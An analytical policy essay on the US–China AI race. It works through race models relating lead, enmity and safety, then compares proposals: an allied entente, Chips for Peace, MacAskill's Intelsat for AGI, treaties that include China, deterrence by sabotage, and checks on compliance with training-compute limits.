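Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by *D*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *D*. If it accepts defeat, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It therefore gains by undercutting when

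*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula but not the inequality, which follows from their payoffs. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower then gets 0.2 whether it undercuts or accepts defeat. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by undercutting and only 0.24 by accepting defeat, so it would undercut.

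The follower never wins in this version, but its ability to cut corners still limits how careful the leader can be. The inequality includes the follower's enmity but not the leader's. If the United States is ahead, the inequality depends on how much China would mind an American victory.

### A bloc in the model

The paper is about teams rather than alliances, so applying its formula to a bloc is only an illustration. The numbers here are invented.

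| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Bloc, enmity unchanged | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Bloc, enmity rises by a third | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Bloc, enmity rises to its maximum | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Deal with the rival that narrows the lead | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |

The bloc makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity does. Here the lead grows by a third, so the bloc makes the race more dangerous if enmity rises above 0.8. In the last row, the leader gives up a third of its lead but halves its rival's enmity, which makes the race as safe as the safest outcome with a bloc.

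Once the lead is as large as enmity, the leader can adopt full safety without losing the race. A bloc in that position gains nothing by tightening its controls further and could reduce safety by angering its rival.

Nobody can measure enmity between governments on such a scale, so we can't use the formula to determine whether a particular chip control is wise. But it does show what supporters and critics of the control disagree about. Supporters expect a large gain in the lead, while critics expect a large rise in enmity, and both could be right.

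### When the follower might win

The stronger team always wins in the 2013 model, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker state a chance. If the leader's score is higher by *k*, its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With *k* = 0.2, the leader wins 73% of the time when *m* is 5 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, since a small cut in safety buys a larger gain in the chance of winning.

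If the follower can win, its safety level matters as well as the leader's. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A very hostile follower that is already fairly close behind risks using the technology to get ahead, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as a wider gap raising risk when enmity is high and lowering it when enmity is low.

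In the 2013 model, a longer lead always reduces the danger if enmity stays the same, but in the later model it can increase the danger when enmity is already high, because the follower becomes desperate. A bloc that pushed a hostile rival slightly further behind could therefore increase the danger even if the rival became no more hostile.

A laboratory experiment weakly supports this idea. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback.

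The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher after an opponent's unsafe choice. Each step of lead was associated with odds about a quarter lower, but only if both players had just played safe, and this estimate barely reached statistical significance. The participants were also individuals risking their own payoff, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries.

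Restraint also becomes easier in the model if a disaster has a lower payoff. Armstrong and colleagues set that payoff at 0, so at maximum enmity a disaster is no worse than a rival's safe victory. If the payoff is instead −*h*, the same derivation gives a safety level of *D*(1 + *h*)/*e*, again with a maximum of 1. With *h* = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75 without a bloc, and from 0.4 to 0.6 with a bloc and maximum enmity. The bloc still lowers safety in this comparison, but both outcomes are safer than before because the follower has more to lose by taking risks.

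*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can each race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states regard catastrophe as bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less and neither is far ahead, both race. Between these cases, under some conditions both would pause if they trusted each other, and under others the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing.

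The last case is awkward for a bloc because a longer lead may make its members confident enough to slow down while giving the outsider a reason to keep racing. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but in the paper's model states also race without restraint when they value victory highly enough.

A long lead might make a later bargain harder. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal holds because the follower can resume racing if the leader breaks its word. In the model, when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Presumably the threat to resume racing is too weak when the follower is far behind. If so, a bloc that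 plans to bargain later should be careful about how far ahead it gets.

### Secrecy

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.9. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 70%. If neither knows even its own, the chance is 55%, because a team cannot tell when it is in a close race.

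Later work limits this result. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when states can see each other's capability than when each knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less. Secrecy can also lead a state to overestimate its rival. They cite the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb.

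Secrecy does more damage when rivals keep watching and responding to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible whenever the firms' best model is too far ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, even without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

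Firms find it harder to hold back when each can hide its latest capability for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. In that case, an allied coalition that kept its best models secret would make it harder for China to trust any promise of restraint, and Chinese secrecy would have the same effect on the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself promotes secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research harder, so secrecy and racing may reinforce each other.

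### Theft and shared ideas

A bloc's lead also depends on how fast its secrets leak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that algorithmic secrets, and potentially model weights, are poorly protected and can easily cross borders. An alliance can help by setting security standards for its members. But if it also gives more governments and companies access to sensitive files, there are more places to steal them from.

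*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In the main example, diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows.

| Change to the follower | Months needed to catch a halted leader |
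|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 |
| Diffusion from the leader halved | 14.9 |

The first two changes represent chip restrictions and the last represents better security. They differ in size, so the table doesn't show that security works better. In a simpler version of the model, a 10% cut in either the follower's research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. But security has another advantage, because a government can hardly complain in public that a foreign company has become harder to steal from.

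Gan takes the starting numbers from a scenario and assumes that chip restrictions do not change how much the follower wants to win. The model can therefore show how much time a restriction might gain, but not whether the follower's anger would cancel the benefit.

The same paper examines when rivals could agree to pause, and finds that a lead can both help and hurt the prospects for a pause. A leader with more time to respond to cheating needs less monitoring, so in the main example a pause remains worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9. This assumes that each side would win half the control at stake in a race. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the pause would stop being worthwhile at month 10.8. The dates are only illustrative, but a bloc that improves its chances in a race gives its rival more reason to cheat on a pause.

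### Fewer racers

Allies could make the race safer by pooling their projects, which would leave fewer teams competing. In the 2013 model, when all teams' capabilities are known, the average gap between the top two teams is wider when there are fewer teams. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 0.9, the chance of disaster is 85% with five teams and 70% with two.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. The model also complicates the case for limiting computing power. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, giving each firm more resources can improve safety when there are few competitors.

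However, an alliance of governments does not merge developers. Pax Silica and NAAIMES leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as competitors, so neither reduces the number of teams. A merger would also have drawbacks that these models leave out, such as losing independent attempts to solve a safety problem and concentrating power in one organisation.

### Fears inside the alliance

Members of a bloc have conflicting fears, which the race models omit by treating the bloc as a single player. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes a choice between supporting an ally firmly and holding back. Firm support risks entrapment, in which a bolder ally drags its partner into a conflict, while holding back risks abandonment, in which the ally no longer helps when its partner needs it.

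These fears affect how an alliance treats its opponent. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War, saw that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He did little about it because he feared France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. Snyder notes that some historians think Germany wanted the war, in which case the alliance may have done less to provoke it than Grey feared.

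The Dutch government faces a version of Grey's problem over ASML's machines. If it backs every American restriction on China, it may suffer Chinese retaliation for a policy it did not design. If it refuses, Washington may give it less access to chips and models. The June 2026 order made the second danger more believable. Several allies could each accept a control they privately think too strict, and together provoke China more than any of them wanted.

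Snyder thought the problem was milder in a world with two superpowers, because a superpower depends less on its allies and can conciliate its opponent without fear of losing those allies. This fits American policy in 2026, when President Trump met President Xi three times while the State Department was enlarging Pax Silica. But Washington needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation for its chip controls to work, which gives those allies some influence.

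### Safety rules are not chip controls

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that rivals can protect themselves with less risk of alarming each other when defensive measures look different from offensive ones. Chip controls look the same to Beijing whether a government imposes them to prevent a dangerous AI system or to keep a competitor weak. A rule requiring American and Japanese developers to test their own models would be easier to recognize as defensive, because it does not deny China anything.

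The race model shows how such a rule could help. Suppose the leading American developer is 0.05 ahead of another American firm with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese developer with an enmity of 0.6. The leader could raise its safety level to 0.5 before the Chinese developer would undercut it, but the American competitor would undercut anything above 0.25. If one rule binds both American firms, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5 without any change in its lead over the Chinese developer or in that developer's enmity.

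A rule for allied developers can also be too strict. If it required a safety level of 0.67, the Chinese developer would win by cutting its safety to just below 0.37, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 63%. An allied government that wants stricter rules must therefore lengthen the lead, reduce enmity or get China to accept a rule too.

Gan finds a similar danger in a more detailed model. When the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk cuts the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with a highly capable but less safe system. A rule that instead devotes 5% of the leader's computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout development lowers the global chance to 41%. Safety rules can therefore raise or lower global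 risk depending on when they slow the leader.

Governments may also avoid strict rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race leads governments to say they support responsible AI while postponing or weakening concrete limits. If so, a bloc that justifies itself by the need to beat China may find it harder to regulate its own developers.

Shared research avoids some of these problems by reducing the speed a team loses when it makes its work safer. Suppose better testing methods cut that loss by a quarter for each unit of safety, and both sides can use them. The leader's safety in the first example then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, as much as it would from the longer lead, without creating a new grievance. If the bloc kept the methods to itself, its safety would rise further, to 0.86, because it would be even harder to beat. But that assumes the leader is certain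 to win. If China might win, the allies have good reason to want Chinese developers to use the best safety methods too.

### How China responded to chip controls

The United States imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. China has since invested heavily in its own chips, but it began doing so before the controls. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and a second one in 2019, the year Washington restricted sales to Huawei. A third fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), followed in 2024. The controls may have made the third fund larger or more urgent, but the dates alone cannot show what China would have spent without the controls.

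China's chipmakers have made progress without catching up. In January 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) described Huawei's Ascend 910C as the best Chinese AI chip, though weaker than Nvidia's top designs. Chinese companies were making an older type of the fast memory that AI chips need and had announced plans for a newer one that year. The paper argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. This objection is weaker if the controls only need to give the allies a few years, but the allies then have to use those years well.

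Chinese developers also learned to do more with less computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with earlier American rules. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. Scarcity is a natural explanation for this shift. However, because the H800 was an American chip, DeepSeek's success does not show what Chinese developers could have done with domestic hardware alone.

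The same researchers looked for a turn towards open models by counting how often developers made their own copies, or forks, of public code for large language models around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 for each Chinese-linked code repository and 0.012 for each American-linked one. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

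Comparing the two countries helps rule out worldwide trends, but other causes could have affected China more. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the October 2022 controls and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to turn to open models. The Chinese government had also promoted open-source software before the controls, and open release helps a company attract users. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused the whole change.

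Open models affect the race by making China less dependent on American companies while also letting Americans learn from Chinese work. Nobody can recall a model after its release, so a chip control that encouraged open release could slow Chinese training but make accidents involving released models harder to contain.

The evidence is firmer that American restrictions reduced the flow of technical knowledge into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in affected and unaffected fields before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the unaffected fields. This comparison is a better test of cause than a list of events, but it mainly measures what American applicants did and provides little evidence about how safely Chinese companies develop AI.

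### Willingness to talk

Chip controls have not stopped China from talking to the United States about AI. The two governments first held official talks in May 2024, after two rounds of controls, and have since affirmed human control over nuclear weapons and agreed to set up an incident channel.

The timing does not rule out that the controls did harm. China might have accepted deeper commitments without them, or it might have joined the talks partly to get them lifted. China has also used talks to protest other grievances, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A chip dispute could lead to a similar suspension, though it would not raise the question of sovereignty that those arms sales do.

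It is even harder to tell which of China's actions were responses to its exclusion from allied safety work. After the allied testing network began, Chinese institutions formed a safety association and launched an open testing initiative, and China founded WAICO. These steps are consistent with exclusion having encouraged China to build alternatives. But China had called for an international institution in 2023, before the allied network existed, and it would probably have wanted a leading role in any case.

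The United States was also restricting China's access to chips throughout this period. If Chinese officials distrust allied safety standards, they may be reacting to the standards, to the chip controls, or to the same governments being behind both. The allies could help separate these causes by letting Chinese developers take a published test on the same terms as everyone else, while leaving the chip controls in place. If the developers took part, that would suggest exclusion had been the main obstacle. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the chip controls might have caused it.

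## Proposals to start with democracies and proposals to include China

Governments that fear a race with China can settle terms among allies first or bring China into the talks from the start. Advocates of both approaches have written detailed plans, and most agree that a close race would be dangerous. They disagree about how long the United States can stay ahead, whether China would accept an offer, and whether anyone could tell if it kept its commitments.

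### Starting with democracies

The best-known version of the allied approach is the "entente" that Dario Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a leading critic of the plan, quotes the essay's central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its adversaries did better by accepting its terms than by competing. Amodei restated the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026.

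In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a more formal agreement that draws loosely on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The philosopher William MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under his plan, "Intelsat for AGI", allied governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.

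| | Entente | Chips for Peace | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins first | Ideologically aligned democracies | The United States and its democratic allies | The United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| What members share | Chips, chipmaking equipment, safety rules and defence | Safety standards and the benefits of AI | One AGI project, with its costs and profits |
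| Offer to outsiders | Membership if they meet the standards | Membership for most states that accept the commitments | Profits and model access if they stop frontier training |
| China's place | Outside unless it meets the standards | Left open | Invited, but not as a founder |
| How it ends | Ideally, the whole world joins | No end date | Permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

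Amodei's coalition would have no authority over its members, but its safety rules could still be demanding. Amodei wants governments to require independent tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up research on the other three. A government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Coalition members would adopt compatible rules, which would also spare companies from satisfying a different regime in each country.

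O'Keefe proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Shared benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulation, while chip controls would stop outsiders from undercutting it. A central organisation would write the standards, and each state would put them into its own law. Inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

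Expulsion is a serious threat only if the coalition can take the benefits back. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect computing power or model weights and then leave with them. Access to a model over the internet avoids this problem because the coalition can switch it off, but the American order of 12 June gave allies a reason to distrust that kind of access.

MacAskill's plan comes closest to the merger of developers that some race models favour. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the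 votes between them, so if countries held all the shares, the founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision.

The plan also guards against an American takeover. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

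Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* bases its proposal on the American-led organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim terms in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's members could tolerate a second satellite network, but a second AGI project would bring back the race that MacAskill wants to avoid.

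Forethought published the plan as work in progress and says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

### Starting with both powers

Scientists have been trying to include China since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

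IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice, urges states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and back independent research on verification. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the group met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. These meetings bind no government, but they can give officials on both sides some shared research and familiar experts to consult if negotiations begin.

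Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, have designed a full international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The restrictions would last until developers could proceed towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, without risks such as human extinction.

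*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post from Continuations, makes a much cruder proposal, under which the two powers would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will need enormous additions of computing power, so even a rough cap would cause a significant delay.

Tegmark would start with national laws instead of a treaty. Each country would permit "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, once it met safety standards. Countries would not permit AGI until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, much as regulators require jet engines to have a very low failure rate. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to adopt them.

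Tegmark has since become more insistent on stopping superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, launched a call to prohibit it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton and five Nobel laureates among the first signatories. In a later post, Tegmark describes a split in the AI safety community and criticises the camp that wants its own side to "race to superintelligence safely".

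### Deterrence without a coalition

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the United States and China to restrain each other through threats, which fits neither approach. If one country seemed close to AI dominance, the other could sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. Knowing this should deter both countries from trying to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

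This kind of deterrence needs no organisation or shared rules, though the strategy recommends communicating more clearly about what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities. It also recommends that states keep advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists, an aim the two rivals could share.

The strategy poses a problem for any allied project that aims for a large lead, since such a lead would provoke sabotage. MacAskill similarly suggests that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes or even war if the United States pursued AGI alone. Partly for that reason, his plan offers non-members a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty.

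Deterring rivals through sabotage is dangerous because a government could overestimate a rival's progress and attack a harmless project, or fail to notice a dangerous one. The attacked country might also retaliate. Openness about large training runs would make such mistakes less likely, so deterrence would work better with some of the monitoring that treaty advocates want.

### How much time a lead buys

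*2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, makes the fullest case that a lead can last. It cited estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, close foreign data centres to Chinese developers, and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. The paper also cited an analysis that put Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

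Chinese developers had stayed within months of the frontier despite this shortage. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. If Anthropic is right, closing these routes should widen the gap. The American rule of 19 November on data centres serving Chinese companies will help to test the claim. If talent and efficient methods matter more, the gap will grow less. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because Chinese models compete with its own.

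There is also a limit to how much time a lead can buy. Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *f* of their former speed, while Chinese developers keep advancing at the old speed. China catches up after

*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

By then the Americans have made *fL* / (1 − *f*) months' worth of progress, so they have gained *L* months for safety work, whatever speed they chose. If they have a 12-month lead and progress at half speed, China catches up after 24 months. The Americans have made 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they have gained 12 months. With a four-month lead, they gain four months. China would take longer to catch up if much of its progress came from copying American work, as in Gan's model.

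Amodei's plan for using the lead has changed. In 2024, he wanted the coalition to scale quickly. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman agreed that development needs to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). About 1,337 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the US government to help pace progress, according to a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

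The slowdown addresses part of Tegmark's objection to the entente. Tegmark argues that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides lose a "suicide race" if either builds AGI that nobody can control. He thinks the entente virtually guarantees that China will race too and that both sides will then cut corners. Amodei also fears a close race. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, basically nothing would stop either from pushing ahead.

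Amodei thinks a lead makes restraint possible, whereas Tegmark thinks trying to gain one provokes rivals. The race formula includes both effects, which work in opposite directions.

They also differ on how much time safety requires. Tegmark thinks AGI is worth waiting another couple of decades for, if necessary. If safety takes that long, a two-year lead would be far too short, and only a halt that included China could provide enough time. If researchers could solve the most urgent problems in a year or two, the lead Anthropic hopes for would be valuable even without China's help.

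### China's reasons to accept or refuse

China's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Besides proposing a slowdown, Amodei had asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The Chinese commerce ministry took this as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation will eventually be needed but wants to widen the American lead over China.

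Amodei could reply that China has more reason to bargain when it is behind. Anthropic argues that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. But China can also respond by building its own chips and waiting until it has more bargaining power. In *The IAEA Solution*'s model, a very large gap can itself prevent a deal.

Amodei's proposed coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. If that is right, China would have to change how it governs before it could join. There are good moral reasons for this condition, but it makes the offer a poor test of whether China would accept safety rules in return for chips.

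*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower exchange, in which an international agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI and only certified states could import advanced chips. China could in principle qualify without becoming a democracy. Certification would add the safety standard that current American export controls lack, but the United States would have to accept that a certified China might also use the chips for its armed forces.

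MacAskill tries to make membership easier for China by leaving Taiwan out of the founding group. China could join later, invest in the project and buy frontier chips. But even if it bought all 23% of the shares reserved for later members, it would lack the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. China would give up independent frontier development for a minority stake in a project that the United States largely controlled.

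Nuclear history suggests that the status China is offered could decide whether it joins an AI agreement. China criticised the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for years, then joined in 1992 as one of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers and gives privileges denied to other members. A US–China agreement on AI could offer China similar standing, but a founding group of American allies could not.

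Some Chinese experts are open to talks. Three American policy researchers, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, visited China shortly before the Beijing summit to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. They concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that there was a basis for structured dialogue. The Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi appeared with Tegmark at an event hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng agreed that uncontrolled AI development threatens humanity, according to a transcript by the newsletter Pekingnology. Tsinghua University described a "rare alignment" between the Chinese and American scholars at the event.

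Such scholars do not decide Chinese policy, and people who attend safety meetings are more likely than most to favour cooperation. Concessions may also do little to change American aims. Pekingnology reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent responded to the Sanders event by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what concession would persuade Washington to share in setting that standard.

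### Checking compliance

Sceptics of a treaty argue that China would sign and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Supporters can point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let each side station inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory. The Soviet government agreed to this after resisting intrusive inspections for decades.

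Scher and colleagues treat verification as central to their agreement because the parties do not trust each other. O'Keefe is less sure that verification can work. Chips might one day carry hardware that reports their use without revealing commercial secrets, but nobody knows whether a determined government could defeat it. O'Keefe also notes that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop.

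Large training runs are the easiest activity to check, as a rough calculation shows. MacAskill's draft treaty requires approval for runs above 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though a training run might achieve only 40% of that. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Electricity needed |
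|---|---|---|
| 66,000 | About 14 months | About 90 megawatts |
| 660,000 | About six weeks | About 900 megawatts |

The larger number is Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A government that gathered all of them at one site could break the limit quickly, but the site would need roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so satellites and spies would have a good chance of noticing it. A site with a tenth of the chips would be easier to hide, but it would have to stay hidden for more than a year to break the limit.

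Checking compliance will become harder if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The treaty would then need a lower limit, as MacAskill's draft allows, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. A ban on dangerous research is even harder to enforce because a few researchers can work on an idea without a conspicuous building. The cap on data-centre power is the easiest of these proposals to check, but it would not stop developers from using their existing data centres more efficiently.

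Starting with democracies makes inspections easier to negotiate, but they are still needed. O'Keefe worries that governments will be too lenient with their own leading companies, or find it hard to regulate AI that they are developing themselves. MacAskill's proposal includes kill switches because the other founding countries might not trust the United States.

According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei said in December that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but questioned whether it would last. Amodei preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. Amodei therefore agrees with the treaty advocates more about the goal than about how to reach it, and better verification could narrow the remaining difference.

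### Talking without giving away secrets

Safety talks could help China if American experts revealed how their best models work. The danger has a precedent in nuclear security, where American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated from the mid-1990s on securing nuclear material and on technology for verifying arms control. The programme ended after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapons designs. The accusation was mainly about espionage outside the programme, but it made even limited cooperation politically impossible.

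Supporters of talks therefore recommend narrow subjects. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists a dialogue on military uses of AI and informal meetings of industry and technical experts among its next steps. Officials don't have to describe a weapon's software to discuss which decisions a human must make. Researchers can likewise develop ways to count chips or confirm the size of a training run without exchanging model weights.

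The drawback of narrow talks is that the safest subjects are often the least useful. To show that a method for controlling AI agents works, an American company might have to reveal how capable its agents are. Both countries would gain from the method, but China might learn more about frontier AI than it revealed. Verification research has a better balance of risks, because each side needs the other to trust its measurements and can test the equipment on ordinary chips.

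Strict chip controls and limited talks are compatible. Anthropic, for example, supports dialogue on safety with Chinese experts in the same paper that calls for tighter controls. The choice is harder when China asks for looser controls in return for deeper cooperation.

### Countries outside both camps

Neither approach gives most countries much influence at the start. MacAskill calls the proposed founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to prevent one nation from making every decision. Tegmark's plan has a similar flaw, since the United States and China would agree on standards and then jointly pressure everyone else.

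MacAskill would give 10% of the shares to countries that stay out of the race as compensation, with half divided equally and half by population. Senegal would receive about 0.04%. That could be worth a great deal if the project transformed the world economy, but it would bring almost no power. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment, so a country with only its free shares would not get a seat.

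O'Keefe suggests involving poorer countries earlier. States that expect to benefit would help write the benefit-sharing commitments from the start, and could choose among cheaper access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity and cash. The proposal responds to governments' prioritisation of capacity-building before the UN Dialogue. But involving these states earlier would take time, and MacAskill favours a small founding group partly because it can agree faster.

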